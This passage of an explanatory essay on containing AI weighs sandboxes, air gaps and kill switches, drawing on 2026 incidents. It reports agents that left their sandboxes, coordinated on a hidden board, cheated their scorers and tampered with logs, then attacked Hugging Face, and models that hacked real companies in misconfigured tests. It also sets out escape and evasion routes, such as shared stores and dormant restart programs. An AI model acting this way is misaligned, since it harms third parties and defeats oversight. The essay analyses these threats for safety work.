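But the layers may share a weakness, such as flawed software or a careless administrator. In the table below, each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, but some of those failures come from a shared cause that makes all three fail at once.

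| How often a shared cause defeats every layer | How often all three layers fail together |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.1% |
| 1% of the time | 1.1% |
| 5% of the time | 5.0% |
| 10% of the time | 10% |

In the bottom row, the second and third layers add no protection. The 1% row is more worrying in practice, because a shared cause that rare is easy to overlook and still makes a complete failure about ten times as likely. A fourth layer would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.01% if all the layers were fully independent, but only from 1.1% to 1.0% with a 1% shared cause. Keepers in that position should look for the shared weakness before they add another barrier.

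Green describes a shared weakness of this kind in a passage that Willison reproduces. Agents isolated in separate sandboxes found that they could leave each other instructions in a shared store of software, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Each sandbox could look sound on its own, but adding more would not have helped because they all relied on the same store. The same is true of layers nested one inside another if they share a weakness. Green then imagines people's personal AI assistants in place of the sandboxed agents, and email or shared documents in place of the store. He thinks that combination has the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads from one machine to the next.

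This is a strong reason to isolate an AI system early. In a closed laboratory, the operators can list the shared components and remove them. Once assistants work through email worldwide, the shared components belong to many organisations, and nobody can remove them without disrupting everyone's work.

The 10% figure also rests on the assumption that failures are accidental. An AI that wanted to get out could look for the shared weakness and try again after a failed attempt. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand independent attempts would give it about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

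### Limits that Turchin accepts

Turchin similarly calculates that if each use of the AI carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error, 1,000 uses leave about a 90% chance that none occurs. He concludes that developers do not need perfect safety if they use a very capable AI rarely. For instance, they could ask it once to write a simpler program that searches for life-extending drugs, and then use that program. Somebody would still have to check the program, and would face the same difficulty Alice did with advice she could not understand.

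His arithmetic is discouraging for public services. At the same error rate, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be only 37% after 10,000 uses and practically zero after a million. A service that answered a billion questions would need an error rate of about one in ten billion to get back to 90%. A level of safety that suits a laboratory may therefore not suit a system with millions of users. These figures do not show that today's services are doomed, because an ordinary chatbot is presumably much less dangerous per answer than the AI he has in mind.

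The calculation assumes that every use carries the same independent risk. An AI waiting for a good opportunity to turn against its owners would behave well until it found one, so a thousand safe answers would be weak evidence that the next would be safe. Bostrom calls the moment when the AI turns against them the "treacherous turn". Turchin hopes to detect the intention after the AI forms it and before the AI learns to hide it, but he admits that this interval could be as short as a millisecond. He also admits that most neural networks are opaque from outside, which makes such an intention hard to detect at all.

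He thinks many independent measures could give a relatively high probability of containing an AI of about human level. His largest concession is that they may not contain a superintelligent one. He therefore argues that the measures should be used to prevent such an AI from coming into existence. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that confinement will inevitably fail at some point, but he thinks it can still be valuable before then, provided that the people in charge use the time to learn what the AI can do and do not make it much more powerful.

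### What isolation gives up

The main objection to all this is the trade-off between safety and usefulness that Bostrom described. Without a connection an AI cannot do several things that people now expect:

- **Search.** It knows only what it learned in training and what its keepers bring in, so people who need current information lose most.
- **Install software.** Programmers often need an agent to fetch tools as it works. Keepers can stock a local collection instead, but somebody has to choose and check everything in it.
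- **Serve the public.** Customers go without the service, and the developer goes without their money.
- **Act for users.** It cannot answer their email, book their travel or pay their bills, so they must do the work themselves or pay someone else to do it.

Better engineering only partly reduces these losses. *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, an article by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks about a popular open-source agent, argues that no sandbox removes the conflict between access and security. It uses Willison's "lethal trifecta" of conditions that together put an agent in danger: reading untrusted material, holding sensitive data and being able to communicate with the outside. An email account supplies all three. Removing any one would make the agent safer but much less useful as an email assistant.

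Developers therefore often settle for partial isolation, in which an agent may reach a short list of approved services. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, explains why such a list is not enough. In its example, an agent could contact only an approved booking service but could change anyone's reservations there. Someone must therefore decide what an agent may do within each service, in addition to using a sandbox to control which services it can reach.

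Some work needs none of the four abilities, which is the best reply to the objection. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy want the container for testing, and a tester can put copies of real software inside it and see whether the AI breaks into them. Mathematicians can ask for proofs that a program can check, and chemists can bring in a fixed set of data and take out a ranked list of molecules to study. Isolation makes such work somewhat slower and less convenient, mainly for the developer and for customers who do not yet depend on the product.

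Testing in isolation is also limited, because a laboratory copy of the internet contains no real strangers, no real money and far fewer systems than the original. A model that behaves well there may encounter something new once it is connected. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, since an attack by the model on its surroundings is a clear reason not to connect it, whereas good behaviour shows only that it passed the tests its testers thought of.

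### Whether developers would keep it

Even if isolation can work, developers may choose to end it. Testing normally ends with a decision to release the product, so isolation during testing is temporary by design. Customers press developers to end it, as does the competition that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes that pressure. A year before the post appeared, the company would have rejected outright the idea of giving its AI enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and Anthropic reports that it has made its developers more productive. The company believes that better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, while the AI's growing abilities and access keep increasing the damage a failure could do. It also says that a company gives up more by not deploying agents as they become able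 to do the work of a person or a whole team.

The likelihood of a failure and the damage it would do can move in opposite directions. If safeguards halve the likelihood while wider access triples the damage, the expected harm rises by half. Anthropic gives no such figures, so its post does not show which effect is larger. It does show that a safety-minded developer relaxed a restriction within a year because the access had become valuable.

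Customers face the same pressure. Thoughtworks restricted OpenClaw on the systems it manages because the agent asks for so many permissions. But according to the same article, the company probably could not keep this restriction indefinitely if such agents prove as productive as their advocates claim. Its security concerns would be just as great, but it would give up more productivity each year by refusing to use the agents.

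A company that isolates its own AI also does not protect anyone from its competitors' systems. Turchin calls boxing a local solution because other researchers may not isolate their systems, through neglect or malice. A developer that keeps its AI disconnected bears all the lost sales, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. Developers therefore have reason to isolate their systems less than the public would want, and to stop sooner, unless a rule also binds their rivals.

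## The view that a connected AI can still be cut off from the machines it runs on

An AI that has reached the internet still needs chips in particular buildings, electricity, and accounts that people open and pay for. Some writers therefore think defenders can stop a connected AI by taking these things away, without cutting off the public's internet access. Few people dispute this for a hosted system, since Anthropic withdrew two models from all their users in June 2026 without disturbing any network. The dispute is about copies that have left their developer's machines.

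Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic over fears about the race to build more powerful AI, thinks a kill switch would probably work on many AI systems for now. He says in Zee News' *‘Before a swarm hacks the internet’* that it would take "quite a lot of switches" because the data centres are so large, but that it is "definitely doable" while a system stays in one place. Like Amodei, he fears that a swarm spreading across the internet could soon put itself out of reach.

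### What defenders can take away

Computing power is the most obvious target. A 2024 paper by university and industry researchers, quoted in HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, calls it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Large data centres are hard to hide, their owners can refuse customers, and inspectors can count the chips. Only a few companies design those chips, so regulators can also intervene before anyone buys them. Software lacks these advantages because anyone with a copy can make another.

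In the same year the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). If an AI copied itself onto such chips, the licensing authority could stop it without entering the building or knowing its address. But today's technology would need better protection against tampering, and countries would have to agree to put it in every advanced chip. Chips already in use would presumably keep working without a licence. HotHardware adds that a remote off switch would attract hackers and could help governments shut down projects they dislike.

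Accounts are easier to cut off because the controls already exist. The software company MuleSoft sells a product that can halt a single request, session or agent, or in an emergency a customer's entire account, and that blocks the credentials the agent needs. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises giving each agent its own identity on the cloud platform where it works, so that staff can revoke its access separately. Both methods leave other customers unaffected, as supporters of this view promise. But they work only on accounts the operator knows about, and agents in tests have already acquired others.

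Cutting the electricity has worked badly in practice, though it seems more decisive. Colgan and colleagues describe two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. They consider a grid cut-off a weak backstop and think a power shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. Even then, officials would have to shut off the backup supply as well, which means getting the operator to cooperate or sending someone to the site.

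### Gruetzemacher's framework

Gruetzemacher puts these targets into a plan for responding to a loss of control. He lists five "survival dependencies", ordered roughly by how much harm people would suffer if each were shut down: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. He thinks an advanced AI needs all five to function on a global scale, although some would be enough for it to survive in one region. Robots and factories matter mainly for a future AI that tries to manage without people, since today humans build and repair the hardware.

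The response depends on whether the loss of control is adversarial or accidental. In an adversarial case, an AI intentionally undermines human control and adapts to whatever defenders do. In an accidental case, no AI is deliberately resisting the defenders. For example, many AI systems might interact too fast for people to follow and exhaust a market's money before anyone can step in.

For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic measures that people install in advance and can reset quickly. American stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safety limits. A circuit breaker for AI would separate systems whose interaction has become dangerous. If the breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

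He recommends escalation against an adversary. Officials would deliberately authorise one step at a time and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. He borrows the idea from theories of nuclear crises. Circuit breakers are politically easy to introduce because similar devices already exist in other industries, whereas escalation needs national-security officials to agree beforehand on who may order what.

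The measures also depend on the severity of the incident, which he divides into three classes.

| Class | What the incident justifies | Against an adversarial AI | In an accidental case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to the shutdown of one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, compulsory human approval |
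| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency controls on computing power |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic harm to people | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links between their infrastructure |

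On this view, the public would stay connected while the AI is cut off. That is true of Class 0 measures and of Class 1 measures that close only particular groups of machines, but not of broad network shutdowns. Class 2 measures would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic circuit breakers at that level because a false alarm would be so destructive. He also doesn't assume that defenders can identify the AI or the infrastructure it depends on, and he thinks indiscriminate disruption may be necessary. His framework therefore supports this view only for the milder measures.

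There may be little middle ground between closing one building and restricting infrastructure widely. He expects an AI that has spread beyond a single data centre to be running in many places, not just two or three.

Still, graded measures would improve on what officials had in June 2026. Lieu, the Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, complains that the government had no options between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". His bill would require companies to be able to throttle a system as well as turn it off.

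Gruetzemacher also sorts adversarial cases by how capable the AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. A highly capable AI that has only just escaped is in what he calls the self-exfiltration window. After an escape, denying the AI hardware is most likely to work during this short period, because it still depends on machines that defenders can identify and has not yet built up spare copies. A swarm of less capable AIs across cloud servers and household devices is a very different problem, because its many copies can replace one another. Anthropic's imagined botnet is an example of such a swarm, and Gruetzemacher accepts that his Class 1 measures may not reach an AI that has spread through consumer devices.

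Gruetzemacher's framework counts the gradual loss of human skills and control through dependence on AI as accidental, but a circuit breaker reacts to sudden changes and may never trip during a process that takes years. Responders may also be unable to tell an accident from an attack. The attack on Hugging Face could be classed as either, and Gruetzemacher admits that he gives no method for telling them apart. A cautious responder could trip the circuit breaker at once, treat the reset as the last step of an escalation, and wait for proof before restoring anything.

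### Removing the threat before restoring services

Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes it. He insists that defenders finish both before they restore services. If copies of the AI were still on the machines, defenders would be back where they were before the shutdown, and people would have suffered through it only for a delay.

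After an accident, neutralising the systems may only require turning off the mechanism that let them coordinate. Engineers could then restart them in a safe mode, with limited functions, while checking them. But an adversarial AI may prepare for the shutdown. In one of his examples, it stores pieces of its weights on many people's devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news and restarts the AI when reports suggest that the emergency is over. The new copy would be slow, but it would have information about how the first attempt failed.

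Vermeer of RAND has proposed building an AI to hunt down the rogue AI, as well as simple programs that would multiply and use up the computing resources the rogue AI needs. Gruetzemacher notes that both are hypothetical and that the hunter would probably need as much freedom as its target, which would leave defenders with a second AI to control. A safer method is to replace the networks and computers entirely, but he doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage already threatened human survival.

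His rule makes sense, but it can make a shutdown much more damaging, because every extra day of searching prolongs the outage and even days without digital infrastructure could break supply chains. A search that finds nothing also cannot prove that no copy is left. Gruetzemacher leaves methods of verification outside his framework, so it specifies when services may return but gives officials no way to know when that condition has been met. This is a smaller problem for a hosted system, because the host knows which machines to check.

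### Preparing people for a shutdown

Gruetzemacher wants governments to secure supplies of food, medicine and power in advance, so that a shutdown would do less harm and officials would be more willing to order one. He writes that researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but that no state has acted on their work.

This preparation changes which shutdowns are worth ordering. He proposes that officials use a class of measures only when an incident threatens roughly as much damage as those measures would cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that shutting down a region's networks would cost $10 billion. An incident threatening $6 billion of damage would not justify it. If local food stores and offline payment systems cut the cost to $4 billion, the same incident would justify it. Officials must also allow for false alarms. If they think a threat has only a 50%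 chance of being real, the threatened damage must be $20 billion to justify the shutdown without preparation, or $8 billion with it.

Other preparations would keep a shutdown possible. Gruetzemacher suggests giving large power plants physical off switches that no software can bypass, and requiring two people to be present to restart the plants. Autonomous robots would stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renewed their authorisation. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits, so their designers would not have to be cleverer than the AI.

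He also hopes that good preparation will deter an AI from attempting a takeover, by making the shutdown a credible threat. This is less convincing, because deterrence only works if the AI knows about the preparations and weighs them. He acknowledges that an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon might take large risks anyway. Backup supplies of food and medicine would be useful in other disasters even if they didn't deter an AI.

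### Finding the hardware and slowing the spread

Defenders can't take away an AI's machines without knowing where they are. In McEachran's article, Charlotte Wilson of the cybersecurity company Check Point notes that AI now runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centres, and says, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the capabilities authorities would need in such an emergency.

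They would first trace the AI to physical hardware, for example through the internet addresses it uses. Hidden marks in its output, or software that recognises AI-written text, might help. At the same time, they would slow its spread by making it harder for the AI to get new machines and money. Cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work platforms could require customers to prove their identity or that they are human. Security teams could try to find weaknesses in other systems before the AI does, and a publicity campaign could ask people not to cooperate with it.

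Identity checks are a relatively mild way to deny an AI resources. Someone who has already proved who they are can keep working, and a person who only reads the news online may never notice the checks. The checks are much more useful before an escape than after it, because an AI already running on hijacked computers doesn't need to rent computers or open an account.

The researchers think an AI that has spread across personal computers would be much harder to stop than one confined to data centres, and they are unsure whether it could be stopped at all. Their suggestions for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and using powerful cyber weapons. By that stage, any of these measures would also harm everyone nearby.

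They also rate how ready each technology is. Authorities could start tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres now, with existing technology. There are no working prototypes yet of chips that securely report their own location, or of methods for monitoring or restricting personal computers. The tools are therefore most developed for large data centres, where the problem is easiest.

A later proposal from the same institute would bring more of the hardware under supervision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would find existing chips through sales records, intelligence work, inspections and measurements of power use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a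 monitored facility. That limit is meant to stop people from training dangerous new models, but it would not stop a copy of an existing model from running on a smaller cluster or on a laptop like Willison's.

### Machines beyond one government's reach

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objected in November 2026 that no single switch could solve the problem. She told Fox News, according to NDTV, that emergency shutdowns at different layers could help "maybe to some extent, but not completely". An AI may run on machines outside US jurisdiction or without any person in charge of it.

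The AI Kill Switch Act illustrates the first difficulty. It would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. But as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains, the company would carry out the order by disabling or throttling its own processes, so the law would depend on its cooperation. The British government made a similar argument about jurisdiction when it rejected a kill-switch amendment in Parliament. According to TechRadar, it said blocking models in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere.

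The owner of a data centre abroad, or the government there, can still close it. The view therefore still holds for hosted systems, but it depends on diplomacy, which may be too slow in an emergency. Gruetzemacher concedes that no country could manage a major, widely distributed incident without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. Scher and colleagues think a coalition of the United States and China could bring in nearly every other country, but they admit that the political will does not yet exist.

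An AI that runs without anyone in charge is harder to cut off. The owners of a few rented servers can still turn them off once somebody tells them the AI is there, but if it occupies thousands of hijacked home computers, somebody would have to reach owners in many countries. Toner's point therefore limits the view to hosted systems and the early stages of dispersal.

### Weights that nobody can recall

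Publishing a model's weights creates a more permanent problem, because anyone can keep a copy as a file on a disconnected drive. A copy needs a chip and electricity only to run, so the stored file can survive a power cut, the closure of every data centre and the cancellation of every account. Defenders can stop copies from running but cannot make sure that nobody has kept one.

*Technical Requirements* warns that once a dangerous model's weights are public, controlling their use becomes very challenging and perhaps impossible. The difficulty depends largely on the hardware a copy needs. If a model runs only on large clusters, cloud companies can still refuse to host it, and inspectors can look for unauthorised clusters. If it runs on a laptop, it doesn't need a hosting company. Once weights are published, the view therefore fails for small models, and very large models can be cut off only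 at the places that have suitable hardware.

That limit also weakens over time if engineers make smaller models with the same ability, or if consumer hardware improves. A model that only a data centre can run this year might later run on a home computer, and the published file will still be available.

The remedies all come before publication. Governments could restrict the release of models with dangerous abilities, and the institute's researchers see no technical obstacle to such a rule. Developers might also build models that work only on particular hardware, which would make a leaked file of little use elsewhere, but that technology is at an early stage. An advocate of cutting AI off from its machines thus ends up agreeing with advocates of early isolation that weights must be kept private from the start.

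### What an off switch assumes

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an off switch works only if people notice the danger in time, trace it and stop it safely. These conditions are harder to meet when several AI systems pass work to one another across organisations. Turning off one system then ends the activity only if the others depend on it or somebody stops them too.

Sienicki and Sienicki name six things that affect whether an intervention can work:

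- whether defenders can locate the process
- whether they can observe what it is doing
- whether anyone has effective authority to intervene
- whether they can isolate or interrupt its parts
- how much important services depend on it
- whether independent backups exist

They write the ability to intervene as a function of these six factors but do not specify the function, so the result is a checklist that cannot be used to calculate a score.

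Hosted systems are relatively easy to locate and isolate, but observation can still fail, so a host with complete control of the machines may not know it has a reason to use that control. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face, Axios reports. Anthropic got less encouraging results when it ran its monitoring ten times against each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight of the 40 every time.

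Automatic limits can make up for some of this weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a safeguard may respond to a warning sign before anyone understands the cause, and that some safeguards block a dangerous action without detecting a threat. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Their analysis is therefore compatible with the view for a hosted system, but it adds conditions that a host can meet with good monitoring, clear authority and tested alternatives. After early dispersal, these conditions are harder to meet because several owners must cooperate. After wide dispersal, the first condition, locating the process, may be impossible to meet.

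Backups need particular care because spare copies of a dangerous AI make it harder to stop, while a spare way of running a hospital or bank reduces the disruption from stopping it. A second AI supplier gives a bank that alternative only if the two suppliers do not depend on the same model or data centre.

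## Whether isolated systems have stayed isolated

Militaries, factories and nuclear operators kept computers off the internet long before any AI needed isolating. Their experience covers about twenty years of real air gaps, but the attackers were people outside trying to get in. Experience with the threat considered here, an AI inside the isolated system, comes almost entirely from 2026, and the barriers in those cases were mostly software.

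### Air gaps before AI

In June 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz even though the computers controlling them had no internet connection. The *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), published by the security company Symantec, reports that the attackers first infected five outside organisations that had a presence in Iran. People with ordinary business at the plant could then carry the program in on removable drives. The attackers could not count on reaching the program once it was inside, so they built its instructions into it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that it disabled about 1,000 centrifuges.

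Stuxnet also spread to about 100,000 other computers, most of them in Iran. Symantec traced the roughly 12,000 infections it could reconstruct back to the five outside organisations. The program may therefore have spread from those organisations and never left Natanz, although early press accounts said it had escaped on an engineer's laptop. This makes Stuxnet weaker evidence than its reputation suggests for the kind of outward escape people fear from an AI.

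The 2008 breach of US military networks also began with a removable drive. William Lynn described it in *Defending a New Domain* (2010), written while he was deputy secretary of defense. Someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the program on it spread unnoticed through unclassified and classified systems. Lynn called it the most significant breach of US military computers up to then. He wrote that the program made it possible to send data to servers under foreign control, but he did not say that any was sent.

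In *Jumping the Air Gap* (2021), Alexis Dorais-Joncas and Facundo Muñoz of the security company ESET reviewed the publicly known sets of malicious tools built for air-gapped networks. They counted 17 over about 15 years, all of which relied on USB drives. Laboratory researchers have shown that a disconnected computer can leak data through sound, heat or radio waves, but Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz found no known attack that used such methods. In 2024 ESET reported that a group called GoldenJackal had also used USB drives to reach air-gapped machines at a European government organisation. Operators of isolated systems therefore need to guard against attacks through USB drives, an ordinary tool that they use themselves.

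Some supposedly isolated networks had connections that their owners had forgotten or never known about. Sean McGurk, who ran a US government cybersecurity centre, told Congress in 2011 that his staff had assessed hundreds of private companies and never found an industrial control network fully separated from the company's ordinary one. On average, they found 11 direct connections between the two. *Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities* (2015), a study by Baylon, Brunt and Livingstone for the British think tank Chatham House, reported that some nuclear plants had remote connections their operators did not know existed.

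In 2003, a worm spreading indiscriminately across the internet entered the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the plant's firewall. It disabled a safety display for almost five hours. Nobody was harmed, because the reactor was already offline and the staff had a backup.

Air gaps have also limited the damage after viruses or attackers got in. In 2016 the operator of the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in Germany found common viruses on a computer connected with the equipment that moves fuel rods, and on 18 removable drives. The viruses needed an internet connection to be of use to their makers, and the computer had none. In 2019 attackers got into the administrative network of India's Kudankulam nuclear plant. The plant's operator said they did not reach the control systems, which it kept separate.

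Reports of this second kind are rare, which makes the record hard to use. When an air gap works, there is usually nothing to report, and owners of secret or dangerous facilities seldom disclose the attacks they have defeated. Many failures also go unreported, because the owner conceals them or never notices them. Baylon and colleagues complained that nuclear operators disclose so few incidents that nobody can judge the extent of the problem.

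ESET's count of 17 sets of tools can't be turned into a failure rate, because nobody outside a few governments knows how many air-gapped networks exist, how many were attacked, or whether one set of tools breached a single network or fifty. If each set had breached one network, the rate would be 1.7% if there were a thousand networks and 0.017% if there were a hundred thousand. The evidence shows that a well-resourced state can cross an air gap with the help of human couriers, but not how often a well-kept air gap fails.

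The attackers in these cases also had an organisation outside that chose the suppliers, prepared the drives and waited for results. A confined AI would already be inside the isolated system, but it would have no accomplices, and one of its keepers would have to carry it out. The model would be small enough to carry. At four bits per parameter, the nine-billion-parameter model described earlier takes up 4.5 gigabytes and fits on a cheap USB stick, and a trillion-parameter model would need 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The keepers of an AI must be at least as careful about what leaves on such drives as people who run power stations are about what comes in on them, which is mostly what they worry about.

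### What "escape" covers

In the AI tests of 2026, models reached the internet in three ways. Sometimes the testers connected the AI on purpose and relied on instructions to limit what it did (deliberate internet access). Sometimes they meant to keep it offline but set up the environment wrongly (misconfigured isolation). Sometimes the AI got past a barrier (isolation overcome).

Only the last condition counts directly against isolation, because it is the one in which there was a barrier to test. A misconfigured test is evidence about the people running it, which matters because people have to set up every barrier, but it gives no reason to think a properly built one would fail. When access is deliberate, the result is evidence about how a connected AI behaves, and that behavior may be a reason to isolate it.

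### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most serious case of AI models escaping isolation. According to OpenAI, it happened while the company was testing the hacking skills of several models, and a research model used only internally drove most of the activity. The models ran with reduced safeguards. They had no direct internet access at first, according to the blogger Dubach, but they found an unintended way out through a component their sandboxes were allowed to use.

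Hugging Face dates the first action it could recover to 9 July. The agents entered its production systems on 11 July, and it cut off their access on 13 July. Dubach counts 17,613 actions by adding the daily totals in Hugging Face's report. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July and announced two days later that its own models had carried out the attack. Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack before OpenAI knew about it.

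OpenAI let three outsiders investigate at the company for six days. Two worked for METR, an organisation that assesses the abilities and risks of AI systems, and one for the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly alone in its own sandbox, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

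The agents seem to have crossed the boundary to get something useful for their task, not to get free. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary with the same title as the full report, writes that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

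OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported. For earlier events, which reflect worst on the company, readers depend on OpenAI's own account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others.

Misra and other security specialists blame the incident on a badly built sandbox. OpenAI calls it a failure of alignment (getting an AI to do what its developers want) as much as a failure of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI traces the behaviour back more than two months before the attack. Its account is convenient, because alignment is an unsolved problem for the whole industry, while a weak sandbox is one company's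 mistake. But both explanations can be true, since either a stronger sandbox or better-behaved agents would have prevented the escape.

If the sandbox was the whole problem, the danger ends when engineers repair it. But if the agents tend to push at any barrier between them and a better score, they will test the repaired sandbox too, and it will have to hold every time. The charge of simple negligence is also harder to support because OpenAI's technical report describes the weakness that let the agents out as previously unknown. Removing the path to the internet would have prevented the escape, whereas fixing every known flaw would not have.

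So the case is evidence against sandboxes that keep a route to the outside for convenience, but not against air gaps, because an AI can reach the internet through software only if a physical connection already exists.

In an earlier test, Anthropic put Claude Mythos Preview in a restricted sandbox and told it to try to escape. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that it succeeded, using a method that Anthropic called "moderately sophisticated". The researcher in charge found out from an unexpected email. The model then published details of what it had done, without being asked to. Because the model was told to escape, the test is good evidence of its ability to do so but almost no evidence of its inclination. The result is also evidence against that particular sandbox, whose strength outsiders cannot judge.

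### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own hacking tests. That same day, it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests. By 30 July it had reviewed 141,006 runs and disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April.

Each model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target. Its prompt stated that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 targeted a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The package was public for about an hour and 15 real systems installed it, according to Fortune (2026), which covered the disclosure on 31 July. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets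 and broke into one company's application. None of the affected organisations noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

The first review missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, most of them only for signs of internet access, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no other case as severe. That is reassuring, although Anthropic relied on its own AI for the search and its first review had been incomplete.

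All four incidents took place in tests built by the same outside partner, so they are not independent failures of isolation and may come from one supplier's way of working. In the air-gap record, too, the weak point belongs to a contractor. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. This is surely right, and it supports the view that isolation works when people achieve it. But a company with plenty of money and expertise wrongly believed for months that these tests were offline.

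Anthropic also changed its mind about why the models behaved as they did. In July it said they seemed to think that everything they could reach was part of the simulation. In September it regretted basing such a strong claim on the models' own reasoning. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points within its original run and varied the evidence it saw. Clearer hints that the targets were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but did little to change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

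Telling an AI that it is offline becomes dangerous when the statement is false, because the model has a reason to treat real companies as simulated. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour in real situations, since the test really was a simulation. Even 30% is too high for anyone to rely on a model's good behaviour if the isolation fails.

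Anthropic also published the best evidence in favour of sandboxes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August, describes a search for sandbox escapes in recent tests of unreleased models. In tests run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tools, the company found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems. The finding covers only recent tests and what automated monitors could recognise. It is still a published success, which owners of air-gapped systems almost never provide.

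The first review does not give enough information to calculate a failure rate. It covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but nobody has said in how many it did. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July involved six runs, so about one run in 23,500 led to an intrusion. That figure does not measure how often isolation failed, or how often a model attacked someone after isolation failed.

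### Tests with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement. It ran a cybersecurity challenge for AI agents 122 times, using several models. AISI found that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Of the 19 such actions it counted, 17 came from Mythos 5 and 2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without the filters that normally block misuse.

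In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get its code accepted by the maintainer of a real software project, who rejected it. Scientific American reports that other agents sent people malicious files, or left accounts and material online that later agents could use. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, the attempts failed and caused no known harm, and it is unclear how far the model recognised that its targets were real.

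AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so none of them broke out of a sandbox, and the incident isn't evidence that isolation fails. About 8% of the runs did go beyond what the testers had allowed, which is evidence about the alternative of giving agents internet access. That rate shouldn't be applied to ordinary use, because it comes from a hacking exercise in which one model took 17 of the 19 actions.

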